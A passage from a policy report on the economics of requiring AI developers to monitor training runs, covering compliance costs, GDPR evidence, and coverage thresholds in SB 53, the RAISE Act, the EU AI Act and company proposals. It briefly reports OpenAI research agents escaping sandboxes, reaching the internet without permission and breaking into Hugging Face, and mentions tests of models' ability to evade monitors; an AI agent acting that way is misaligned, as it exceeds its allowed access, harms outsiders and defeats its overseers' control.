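Timing can create a barrier in Stigler's sense. If a monitoring rule takes effect in January, a company that finished training its model in December can keep selling it without having paid for monitors during training, while a challenger that starts in January has to pay for them. By the figures above, the challenger pays an extra $100 million in running costs alone on a $1 billion compute budget. Hospitals that opened before a state's certificate-of-need law have a similar advantage.

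This advantage lasts only while the older model can compete, since the incumbent's next training run falls under the rule. It may last longer if the incumbent builds its next model on the old one and does not have to repeat the earlier RL training. Established developers have also made mistakes that a newcomer can avoid. OpenAI paused some training while it rebuilt its research environments, and it has publicly described some of the controls it adopted. By Stigler's test, the cost of learning how to isolate a model may therefore fall more heavily on the incumbent.

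A challenger is worse off if it must rent its monitor from a rival. An automated investigator needs a capable model to work out what an agent is doing, and a new company may not have one until it finishes its training run. If a rival rents out a suitable model at 50% above cost, the challenger's overhead is 30% of its monitored inference instead of 20%. With half of its compute monitored, it pays $50 million a year more than an incumbent with the same budget that runs its own model at cost. This would be a barrier to entry under both Bain's and Stigler's definitions.

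Another of Schmalensee's models gives some idea of how much such a difference matters if monitoring continues after release, so that the markup falls on every unit sold. Demand is again Q = 1 − P, and there are no fixed costs. Suppose the incumbent can serve a customer for 0.20 and each newcomer for 0.24. Newcomers all stay out only if their cost is above 0.60, halfway between the incumbent's cost and the highest price any customer would pay. At 0.24 they enter, and if there are enough of them the price falls to 0.24, which leaves the incumbent a margin of 0.04 on each sale. A modest markup on rented monitoring would thus leave the market open, but customers would pay for it and the incumbent would profit.

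A refusal to rent could do more damage. The U.S. Delegation to the OECD reports that American competition agencies have occasionally found entry unlikely because newcomers could not obtain an essential input. Most of those cases involved scarce natural resources, but the same problem can arise with a key part for a manufactured product. A rival that agreed to supply the monitor might see training records that the challenger would want to keep secret. An open-weight model that was good enough at monitoring would remove the dependence on rivals and limit what they could charge.

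A challenger that rents a model for monitoring would still need to build its own activation classifiers, so some of the fixed cost would remain. A rival's classifiers read the internal activity of the rival's own models and would not fit the challenger's. Without low-compute classifiers to select what looks suspicious, the challenger would have to send far more activity to the expensive investigators.

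An independent company that sold monitoring as a service could spread that cost over many customers. Suppose a start-up with $100 million of compute could buy half of the $20 million of fixed work this way and had to do the rest itself. If 20 customers shared the purchased half, each would pay $500,000 before the seller's profit, and the start-up's total burden would fall from 30% to 20.5%. With only three customers, which may be more realistic because few companies train models near the frontier, it would fall to 23.3%. The start-up would still have to isolate its own systems and decide for itself when to stop a run.

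### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a large-scale test of these ideas. Since May 25, 2018, regulators have been able to fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide revenue for mishandling the personal data of people in the EU. The law covers firms of every size, and economists expected large firms to cope with it more easily.

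Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, examined the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video hosting. During 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites through a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which suppliers the browser contacted each time. One week after GDPR enforcement began, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%. Most of the fall came within days of the enforcement date.

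Small suppliers lost more than large ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, which runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Its level is still low because the calculation treats all kinds of supplier as one market. The clearest sign of an advantage for large firms was that sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's in 98.9% of cases.

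By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and the overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, but advertising, which regulators watched most closely, remained 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trusted the short-term results more, because the use of suppliers had been growing before the law and they had no group of unaffected websites for comparison. Enforcement was also weak, with no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the recovery may show only that websites stopped worrying about enforcement. The study measured market shares, not prices, so it doesn't show whether anyone paid more.

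Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found higher concentration among suppliers. Sites serving audiences outside the EU cut their connections to suppliers too, although the law did not bind them. Because the finding on concentration matches the earlier result, the rise is less likely to be a quirk of one sample.

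It is less clear that fixed compliance costs caused this. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large suppliers because those suppliers offered better products or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. Something similar could happen in AI if a bank or a hospital preferred a developer whose monitoring it trusted. The effect would probably be weaker, since a website could be liable for what its suppliers did with visitors' data, while an AI developer's customer has no such responsibility for how the model was trained. In either case, the advantage comes from reputation, so a small developer would not remove it by cutting its overhead.

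The same data cover suppliers that help websites comply with privacy law. Use of these suppliers more than doubled by the end of 2018, although very few sites used one. The market also became much more concentrated, with its concentration index rising from 3,825 to 5,985. An industry that sells monitoring to AI developers might likewise end up with only one or two large sellers.

A second study of the GDPR looked at whether small producers stayed in business. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. In the paper's model, a developer creates an app if it expects revenue to exceed the cost of development, which it cannot get back if the app fails. The law raises that cost and reduces the revenue. The owner of an existing app knows what the app earns and only has to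 compare that with the cost of compliance. A newcomer has to pay for both development and compliance before it knows whether anyone will want the app.

Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the available apps, which few people had been using, left the store around the time the law took effect. After that, the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%, and new apps' share of usage, adjusted for their age, fell by 45.3%. Because the two declines were similar, Janßen and colleagues infer that the missing apps would have been about as successful, on average, as the ones that appeared. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the law would have kept out mainly unpopular ones, and usage would have fallen much less than entry. The researchers estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by 32% in the long run.

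The figure for departures is open to doubt. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes much of the fall to Google, which announced in December 2017 that apps must meet a minimum technical standard and then removed many that their owners had not updated. The number of apps in Apple's store barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2018. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law drove out a third of all apps.

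Google's clear-out is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because entry also dropped by about half in Apple's store, which the clear-out did not affect. But entry began to drop before the law applied. Janßen and colleagues think that developers were anticipating the law, as their model predicts, though some other change in the app business could have produced the same pattern. They looked for unaffected apps to use as a comparison but found none. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% for developers in six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected apps worldwide or much of the loss had another cause.

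Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are more direct evidence that the law mattered, but they don't come close to accounting for a third of all apps.

None of these percentages can be applied to frontier AI. An app may cost little to make and earn little, so a few days of legal work can make it unprofitable, while a frontier developer has already committed hundreds of millions of dollars. The GDPR also reduced revenue from advertising and data sales, which monitoring a training run does not do. The difference between new and existing products does apply to AI. A developer with a successful model can pay for monitors out of known revenue, while a challenger must pay for them before it has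 sold anything. The finding about unpredictable success also applies if investors are as bad at picking AI companies as developers are at picking apps. A cost that discourages challengers would then keep out some that would have done well.

### Compliance costs by size of firm

Studies of the GDPR show what happened to markets but do not measure what each firm spent on compliance. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share of American firms' wage bills that went to following regulations from 2002 to 2014. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each was connected with regulation, then combined the ratings with a government survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces. The average share was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined regulatory work.

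Trebbi and colleagues found that the share of wages spent on compliance rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declined. If compliance were a purely fixed cost, the smallest firms would have the highest share. Firms with about 500 employees had a share 47% greater than the smallest firms and 18% greater than the largest, so the largest firms' share was about a quarter greater than that of the smallest.

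Two causes seem to account for most of the curve. The share rises at first because many American rules exempt small businesses or have lighter requirements for them, and it falls later because large firms can hand compliance to full-time specialists. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that inspectors being more lenient with firms of some sizes mattered much.

A well-funded challenger in AI could easily have around 500 employees, which might make it too large for an exemption and too small to spread its costs as the largest developers do. The study probably understates the burden on entrants for two reasons. It covers only firms that already existed, so it leaves out those that regulation discouraged from starting. It also omits the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them, which may be a large part of what a new AI developer has to pay.

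Banking fits the idea of a fixed cost more closely. In the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters*, Dahl, Meyer and Neely analysed a survey of what community banks spent on compliance in 2014, including staff, legal advice and data processing. Compliance made up an average of 8.7% of noninterest expenses (running costs other than interest) at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and 2.9% at banks with between $1 billion and $10 billion. A follow-up used answers from more than 1,000 banks between 2014 and 2016 and found a smaller gap, with the smallest banks spending nearly 10% and the larger ones just over 5%, according to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*.

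The banks estimated their own compliance costs, which may be hard to separate from lending costs at a small bank where the same person makes loans and fills in forms. Siems (2025) noted that few studies had used robust methods to test the size of the burden, although people had long regarded compliance as a fixed cost that falls hardest on small banks.

Even taken at face value, the survey suggests that compliance in banking is far from a purely fixed cost. Every bank in the larger group had at least ten times the assets of any bank in the smallest group. If running costs rise in proportion to assets, a purely fixed compliance cost would be at least ten times as large a share of running costs at the smallest banks. The survey found that the share was three times as large in 2014 and about twice as large in the follow-up, so much of the cost must have grown with bank size.

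Staff made up more than 60% of the banks' compliance costs. Compute accounts for much more of the cost of monitoring, especially for a large developer. In the example with a fixed cost of $20 million, the 33 employees cost $16.5 million. That is about 14% of monitoring spending for a challenger with a $1 billion compute budget, and 55% for a start-up with a $100 million compute budget. The banks' experience is therefore a better guide to the start-up's position than to the challenger's.

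## Which developers the rules and proposals cover

As of December 2026, no AI law in California, New York or the European Union requires developers to run compute-intensive monitors over their own training. The laws require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find, and the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. The third premise, that small developers would be covered, therefore fails under current law, though several proposals could change that. Whether a well-funded challenger or a small research group would then have to run such monitors depends on the coverage threshold, which is the level of training compute, revenue, spending or capability above which a rule applies.

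### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has two thresholds. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications), counting RL training as well as pretraining. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model above that threshold and report serious safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

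The framework has to cover the risk that a model will get around human oversight during internal use. A company could meet this duty with a monitoring system like OpenAI's or with something much lighter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on frontier companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. But a company that voluntarily writes monitoring into its framework must then carry it out, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This duty applies only to the company that made the commitment, and it can later amend its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

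New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, regardless of revenue. The amended act uses California's two thresholds instead. The change matters a great deal for a well-funded challenger, which can spend $100 million on compute long before it earns $500 million. The act's duties are similar to California's, but the deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. Illinois has a similar framework, according to Ziosi.

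The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is an exception. The Act has no revenue test. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

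Of the three laws, the EU's comes closest to requiring monitoring, because the risks that developers must reduce include those arising from development itself. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes loss of control among the risks to assess. It lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as one of several possible safeguards, but it sets no amount of monitoring and lets developers choose measures that suit the risk. A regulator might decide that a company whose agents had already escaped their sandboxes could not meet its duties without monitors, but that decision would be based on the company's own risks and would not set a fixed overhead.

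The Act also excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting anything on the market. OpenAI had no plans to release the research models whose agents reached the internet without permission in 2026. A law focused on products can miss the kind of research where OpenAI's monitoring would have been most useful.

The Code allows small firms simpler ways to show that they comply. The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A challenger with 200 employees, no sales and $1 billion to spend on chips could therefore qualify, unless its investors' stakes tie it to a larger group. It would still have to reduce the same risks as a large company.

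Two further California measures from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern those who check developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 provided for private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would bring some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to register with the state. Neither original version required developers to monitor training, but a certifier could make monitoring a condition of its certificate. Developers would then face private standards, which might not distinguish between large and small companies as SB 53 does.

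A court could also order monitoring without any AI statute. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the company's practices were a "public nuisance" under state law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the attorney general accused the company of making agents without the "safeguards and monitoring" needed to protect users. An order would bind only OpenAI, but public nuisance law has no compute or revenue threshold, so a victory for the state would give developers of any size a reason to monitor agents that could attack outsiders.

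### Proposals that could go further

Anthropic (2026) recommended in its June *Advanced AI Framework* that a law cover a developer only if it builds models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The newer proposal raises the revenue cutoff fivefold and leaves the spending cutoff roughly unchanged. It also mentions a capability threshold, because dangerous models may come to need less compute, but gives no date or definition for one.

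The framework summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require covered developers to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish risk reports every six months, hire independent evaluators and secure their whole development environment. It would not require them to run monitors over training. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need power to block dangerous deployments. An agency with that power could in practice require monitoring by refusing to accept risk assessments without it.

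Five months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would apply as early as the start of training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of the frontier. The first would require a company to assess its risks, including monitoring risks, each time it begins training or internally deploying a new frontier model, according to the proposal as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and would check that safeguards work as the company describes. Under the second principle, the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, according to *Anthropic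 CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

These principles could lead to a monitoring requirement even if no legislator wrote one. To begin a training run, a company would have to describe its monitoring, an outside evaluator would inspect it, and the government could stop the run if the results were poor. These duties would apply to frontier companies, so whether a new competitor had to meet them with its first model would depend on how "frontier" was defined. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project favours stronger limits on AI development, supports the requirements for assessment and evaluators, but expects decisions about blocking runs to involve disputed judgments that the science of risk assessment cannot yet settle. That uncertainty is a problem for a new company because it has no track record to cite.

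Two federal bills, the Frontier Act and an Anthropic draft that leaked in October, bear on whether developers would face one threshold or many. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, that would have overridden a good deal of state law. He also lists criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who thought the draft would make it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. In an essay a month later, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei instead argued that a federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas. If states did so, a challenger could be below the federal threshold but above California's.

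OpenAI called for national rules in September, and in November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a proposal that depends directly on monitoring. Developers would agree on "common limits" for their models and commit not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, according to the text reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). After passing the first limit, developers would work towards the next.

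Pachocki would base the limits partly on log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text, so a lower number means a better model. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Pachocki expects major new capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

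One problem is that developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to −900 for both. If one developer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss is 0.90. If the other cuts it into 1,250, its model's loss is 0.72 and appears much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would distort a simple comparison in this way. Measuring loss per character would remove the distortion if everyone also used the same test text. Developers would also have to reveal their results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

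A larger problem is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's earlier models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers into heavier RL training. A developer that shifted compute into RL training would have more monitored inference, and so a larger monitoring bill, for the same total compute.

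Anthropic's alternative combines tests of the finished model's capabilities, tests of its ability to escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building the next model. Both companies have proposed limits that depend on whether developers can monitor a model, but neither has proposed a minimum monitoring overhead.

| Rule or proposal | Whom it covers | Main duties | Is monitoring of training required? | Status |
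|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Disclose practices, risks and incidents | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as California | Similar, with faster incident reports | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents | Not by name | In force |
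| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ operations, and $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Tests, risk reports, outside evaluators, security | No, but an agency might insist on it | Proposed June 2026 |
| Amodei's principles | Frontier companies | Risk assessment when training begins; possible government veto | Probably, in practice | Proposed November 2026 |
| OpenAI's common limits | Developers that agree to them | Stop at each limit until monitoring improves | Probably, in practice | Proposed November 2026 |

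Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, who expects the incoming Democratic majority to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto any bill that passes.

### How each threshold treats three developers

Suppose a future law required monitoring with a 20% overhead. Three hypothetical developers show how much the choice of threshold would matter. The first is a large incumbent with a compute budget of $10 billion a year. The second is a well-funded challenger that spends $1 billion on compute, plus staff costs, and has no revenue. The third is a small research group that spends $5 million adapting an open-weight model.

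| Threshold | Large incumbent | Well-funded challenger | Small research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if its largest model is above the line | Depends on the size of its model | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dangerous capability, such as advanced hacking | Yes | Yes, if its model succeeds | Yes, if the model it adapts is capable enough |

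**Training compute.** The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from an industry body, describes training compute as fairly easy to measure but an imperfect stand-in for risk. One advantage is that developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, both of which are assumptions, then reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. The challenger could afford to cross California's threshold seven times in a year, while the research group could not afford to cross even the EU's.

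SB 53 would not cover the group merely because of the compute that went into its starting model, since the law covers only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 10²⁵, which would cost $14 million at the same prices. A group with $5 million would be well short of that.

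Whether the challenger crosses the 10²⁶-operation threshold is less clear than it was a year ago. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records. The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that, according to a later clarification, the figure includes RL training. Another user guessed that Anthropic's most powerful models, such as Mythos, had used more.

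SB 53 still covers Anthropic if any model it has trained is above the law's compute threshold. But the duty to publish information about a new model applies only if that model is above the threshold, and many of 2026's leading models were apparently below it. A challenger whose only model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train would not be a frontier developer under SB 53, so it could compete with Claude without having any duties under the law. A less efficient company that needed twice the compute for the same result would have to comply.

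The EU's lower threshold would cover this challenger, but it will also become outdated. Without updates, it can end up both too narrow and too broad. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and would fall below the EU's threshold in the fourth. Meanwhile, chips keep getting cheaper, so companies with modest budgets can cross a fixed threshold by training large models that are nowhere near the frontier.

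**Revenue.** A revenue test burdens the challenger least. A company with no sales has no extra duties however much it spends, and under SB 53 the heavier duties begin only in the year after revenue passes $500 million. If the challenger released its first model in 2027 and earned $600 million that year, the duties would start in 2028, when it would have customers to pay for them. A monitoring rule with this test would add no overhead to the first model's training run, which decides whether the company can enter the market. However, a training accident can happen before the company has sold anything, and revenue has little to do with the danger of an unreleased model.

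**Spending.** By contrast, the $1 billion test in Anthropic's framework would cover the challenger in its first full year, even with no revenue, because its compute spending alone reaches the threshold and its salaries push the total above it. If the law then required monitoring, the company would have to pay the $120 million estimated earlier from its investors' money. Among the measures in the table that do not depend on a model's abilities, spending is the most likely to make the third premise true for this kind of company.

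A spending test does separate the challenger sharply from the largest incumbents if the threshold is high enough. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. That total includes the cost of serving customers, so not all of it would count as research spending. But a threshold of $5 billion a year would probably cover the largest companies, and the challenger would be far below it. The $1 billion figure dates from Anthropic's 2025 proposal, and the company's own compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

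**Capability.** Of the four tests, a capability test tracks danger most closely. OpenAI already uses one for its own monitoring, which begins with models at least as capable as Sol. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability a better guide to risk than compute, though still an indirect one. A capability test is also the only one that could cover the small research group. If an open-weight model with advanced hacking ability became available, a group that adapted it on a $5 million budget would be covered from the first day, and the fixed costs of monitoring could exceed its whole budget.

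Capability is also the hardest of the four to apply in advance. A model can gain a dangerous ability halfway through a training run, and the developer may find out only from later tests. A cautious challenger would therefore set up its monitors before it knew whether the law required them, and would pay the fixed costs even if its model turned out to be harmless. A group that starts from an existing model has an easier time, since the original developer may already have published test results. In that case, the group would only have to test whether its own changes had made the model more dangerous.

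### The jump in cost at the line

A threshold can discourage growth because a developer that crosses it takes on the whole cost of compliance at once. Suppose a law requires monitoring from developers that spend more than $1 billion a year, and that all of this spending goes to compute. If monitoring adds a 20% overhead on half the compute and $20 million in fixed costs, a company that raises its spending from $999 million to $1,001 million goes from paying nothing for compliance to paying about $120 million a year.

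A company with $1.1 billion to spend can stay at the line, get $1 billion of compute for building models and keep $100 million. If it crosses, it first pays $20 million in fixed costs, and each dollar of such compute then costs $1.10 with monitoring, so it gets only ($1,100 million − $20 million)/1.1, or $982 million. It would spend $100 million more and get $18 million less compute for building models. Crossing the line buys additional compute for building models only if a company has more than $1.12 billion to spend. Companies with between $1 billion and $1.12 billion have a reason to stop growing, or to delay growth until they can jump the whole gap.

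The effect can be stronger with a training-compute threshold, because developers give up so little by staying below it. A company that planned a training run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by 2% with almost no loss in model quality. At the earlier prices, the run costs about $140 million. If half of it were monitored inference, staying below the threshold would save the company $14 million on monitors and, if it had no other model above the threshold, $20 million in fixed costs.

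Existing laws also have jumps, but smaller ones. When a developer's revenue passes $500 million, California's SB 53 requires it to write and follow a safety framework and report more to the state. If that took ten people at $500,000 each, it would cost $5 million, or 1% of revenue. Few companies would turn down sales to avoid that cost. A company might still try to divide itself up, which is why SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue. Casper and colleagues' rule for compute treats partners as a single developer for the same reason.

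### Regulating the company or the model

A model-based law applies when a model has some property, such as a certain amount of training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should instead apply to large developers as companies, perhaps based on their total yearly spending on AI research or compute. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

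Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Many people had expected OpenAI's next advance to come from a far larger training run, but o1 improved through reinforcement learning and by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that the bill would not have covered o1-mini. Kaplan's disclosure two years later also supports their view, and it concerns a whole year's releases by a leading company.

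They also doubt that anyone can define training compute precisely enough for a statute. Developers use models to write training data for other models, and it is unclear whether the compute for that should count. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so some of the work happens twice. A future model might keep learning while customers use it, and then all its use would be training. Different states could settle these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose the counting method that kept them below the threshold. Regulators would have to audit training runs just to find out which companies the law covered.

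Monitoring fits company-based regulation well. OpenAI's monitors cover many models, including some that it will never release, so their effectiveness depends on how the company runs its research clusters as a whole. A law that applied the monitoring duty only to models above a threshold would leave gaps wherever the company experimented with smaller ones. A company-based law would still need a test for which companies to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest spending, which would cover a challenger before it had earned anything, whereas a revenue test would exempt it until it had succeeded commercially.

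The main objection to any size test is that exempting small developers also exempts any risky models they build. Anthropic's 2025 proposal asked for exemptions to spare start-ups and small developers whose models posed little risk. That is reasonable as long as small companies have weak models, but distillation and open-weight releases make this less certain. Stanton quotes Amodei as arguing against relying on voluntary safety because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. The same reasoning applies to a company that the law exempts.

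Ball and Ramakrishnan would answer that a handful of companies, perhaps five to ten in the United States, build the most advanced systems, and that new dangers will probably appear there first. They want regulation mainly to produce evidence about those dangers while the dangers are still uncertain, and monitoring the leading companies is enough for that. But it is not enough to prevent accidents once a dangerous ability has spread, because the law doesn't cover many of the developers that could then cause one.

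The risk an exemption leaves depends partly on how much the exempt developers run their models. If every attempt at a task carried the same small chance of a break-out, a group with $5 million of compute would have one two-thousandth as many accidents as a company with $10 billion. One such group would add little risk, but two thousand of them would together be as dangerous as the large company. They would probably be more dangerous, since few could afford strong isolation or staff to answer an alarm at night.

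## How monitoring compares with the other costs of reaching the frontier

Monitoring is a small part of the cost of entry for a well-funded challenger. Under the assumptions used so far, it would add 4% to 9% to the spending of three AI companies whose costs are roughly known, and would delay a model by a few weeks. The fourth premise, that monitoring costs a lot compared with everything else a new developer has to buy, is therefore weak for most companies that could try to build a frontier model. It is stronger for start-ups that have little money and spend most of it on RL training.

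### Chips, staff and data

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023.

Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing shows $895.4 billion of commitments to buy compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company had an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo attributes the swing to $5 billion of short-term compute. Revenue growth also slowed, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third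 quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Very little of this money goes into the final training run of any one model. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that, at the chip prices assumed earlier, the final run cost less than about $140 million for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The rest of the money pays for experiments, failed runs, other models and service to customers. A challenger that budgeted only for the final run would badly underestimate its costs, whether or not it used monitors.

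Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI compares their spending with Anthropic's, which it estimates from press reports. The last two rows of the table add a hypothetical monitoring cost, made up of a 20% overhead on half of research and development (R&D) compute and the fixed $20 million a year assumed earlier.

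| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Hypothetical monitoring | 430 | 29 | 28 |
| Monitoring as a share of expenses | 4.4% | 9.3% | 9.1% |

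Without the fixed cost, the shares would be 4.2%, 4.5% and 5.9%. Monitoring would have increased MiniMax's loss for the period from $261 million to $290 million. Investors willing to cover the smaller loss would probably have covered the larger one, but they would have noticed the difference. This breakdown does not list data separately, so the cost of buying or licensing it cannot be compared with the cost of monitors.

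Staff may cost more than in the earlier examples. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI awarded its employees $6 billion in shares in 2025, and estimates an average salary of $310,000 plus about 40% in benefits. With the shares spread over about 3,500 employees, shares, salary and benefits together come to roughly $2.1 million per employee. At that rate, the 33 monitoring staff in the earlier example would cost about $70 million a year instead of $16.5 million, although most of it would be in shares. But a challenger that had to match OpenAI's pay would have to match it for researchers too, and 300 researchers would cost about $640 million a year.

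### Who can raise the money

Three AI developers raised 52% of all venture capital worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. KPMG (2026) counted $330.9 billion across 8,464 deals, including $122 billion for OpenAI, $30.6 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone raised $65 billion of the $227.4 billion total.

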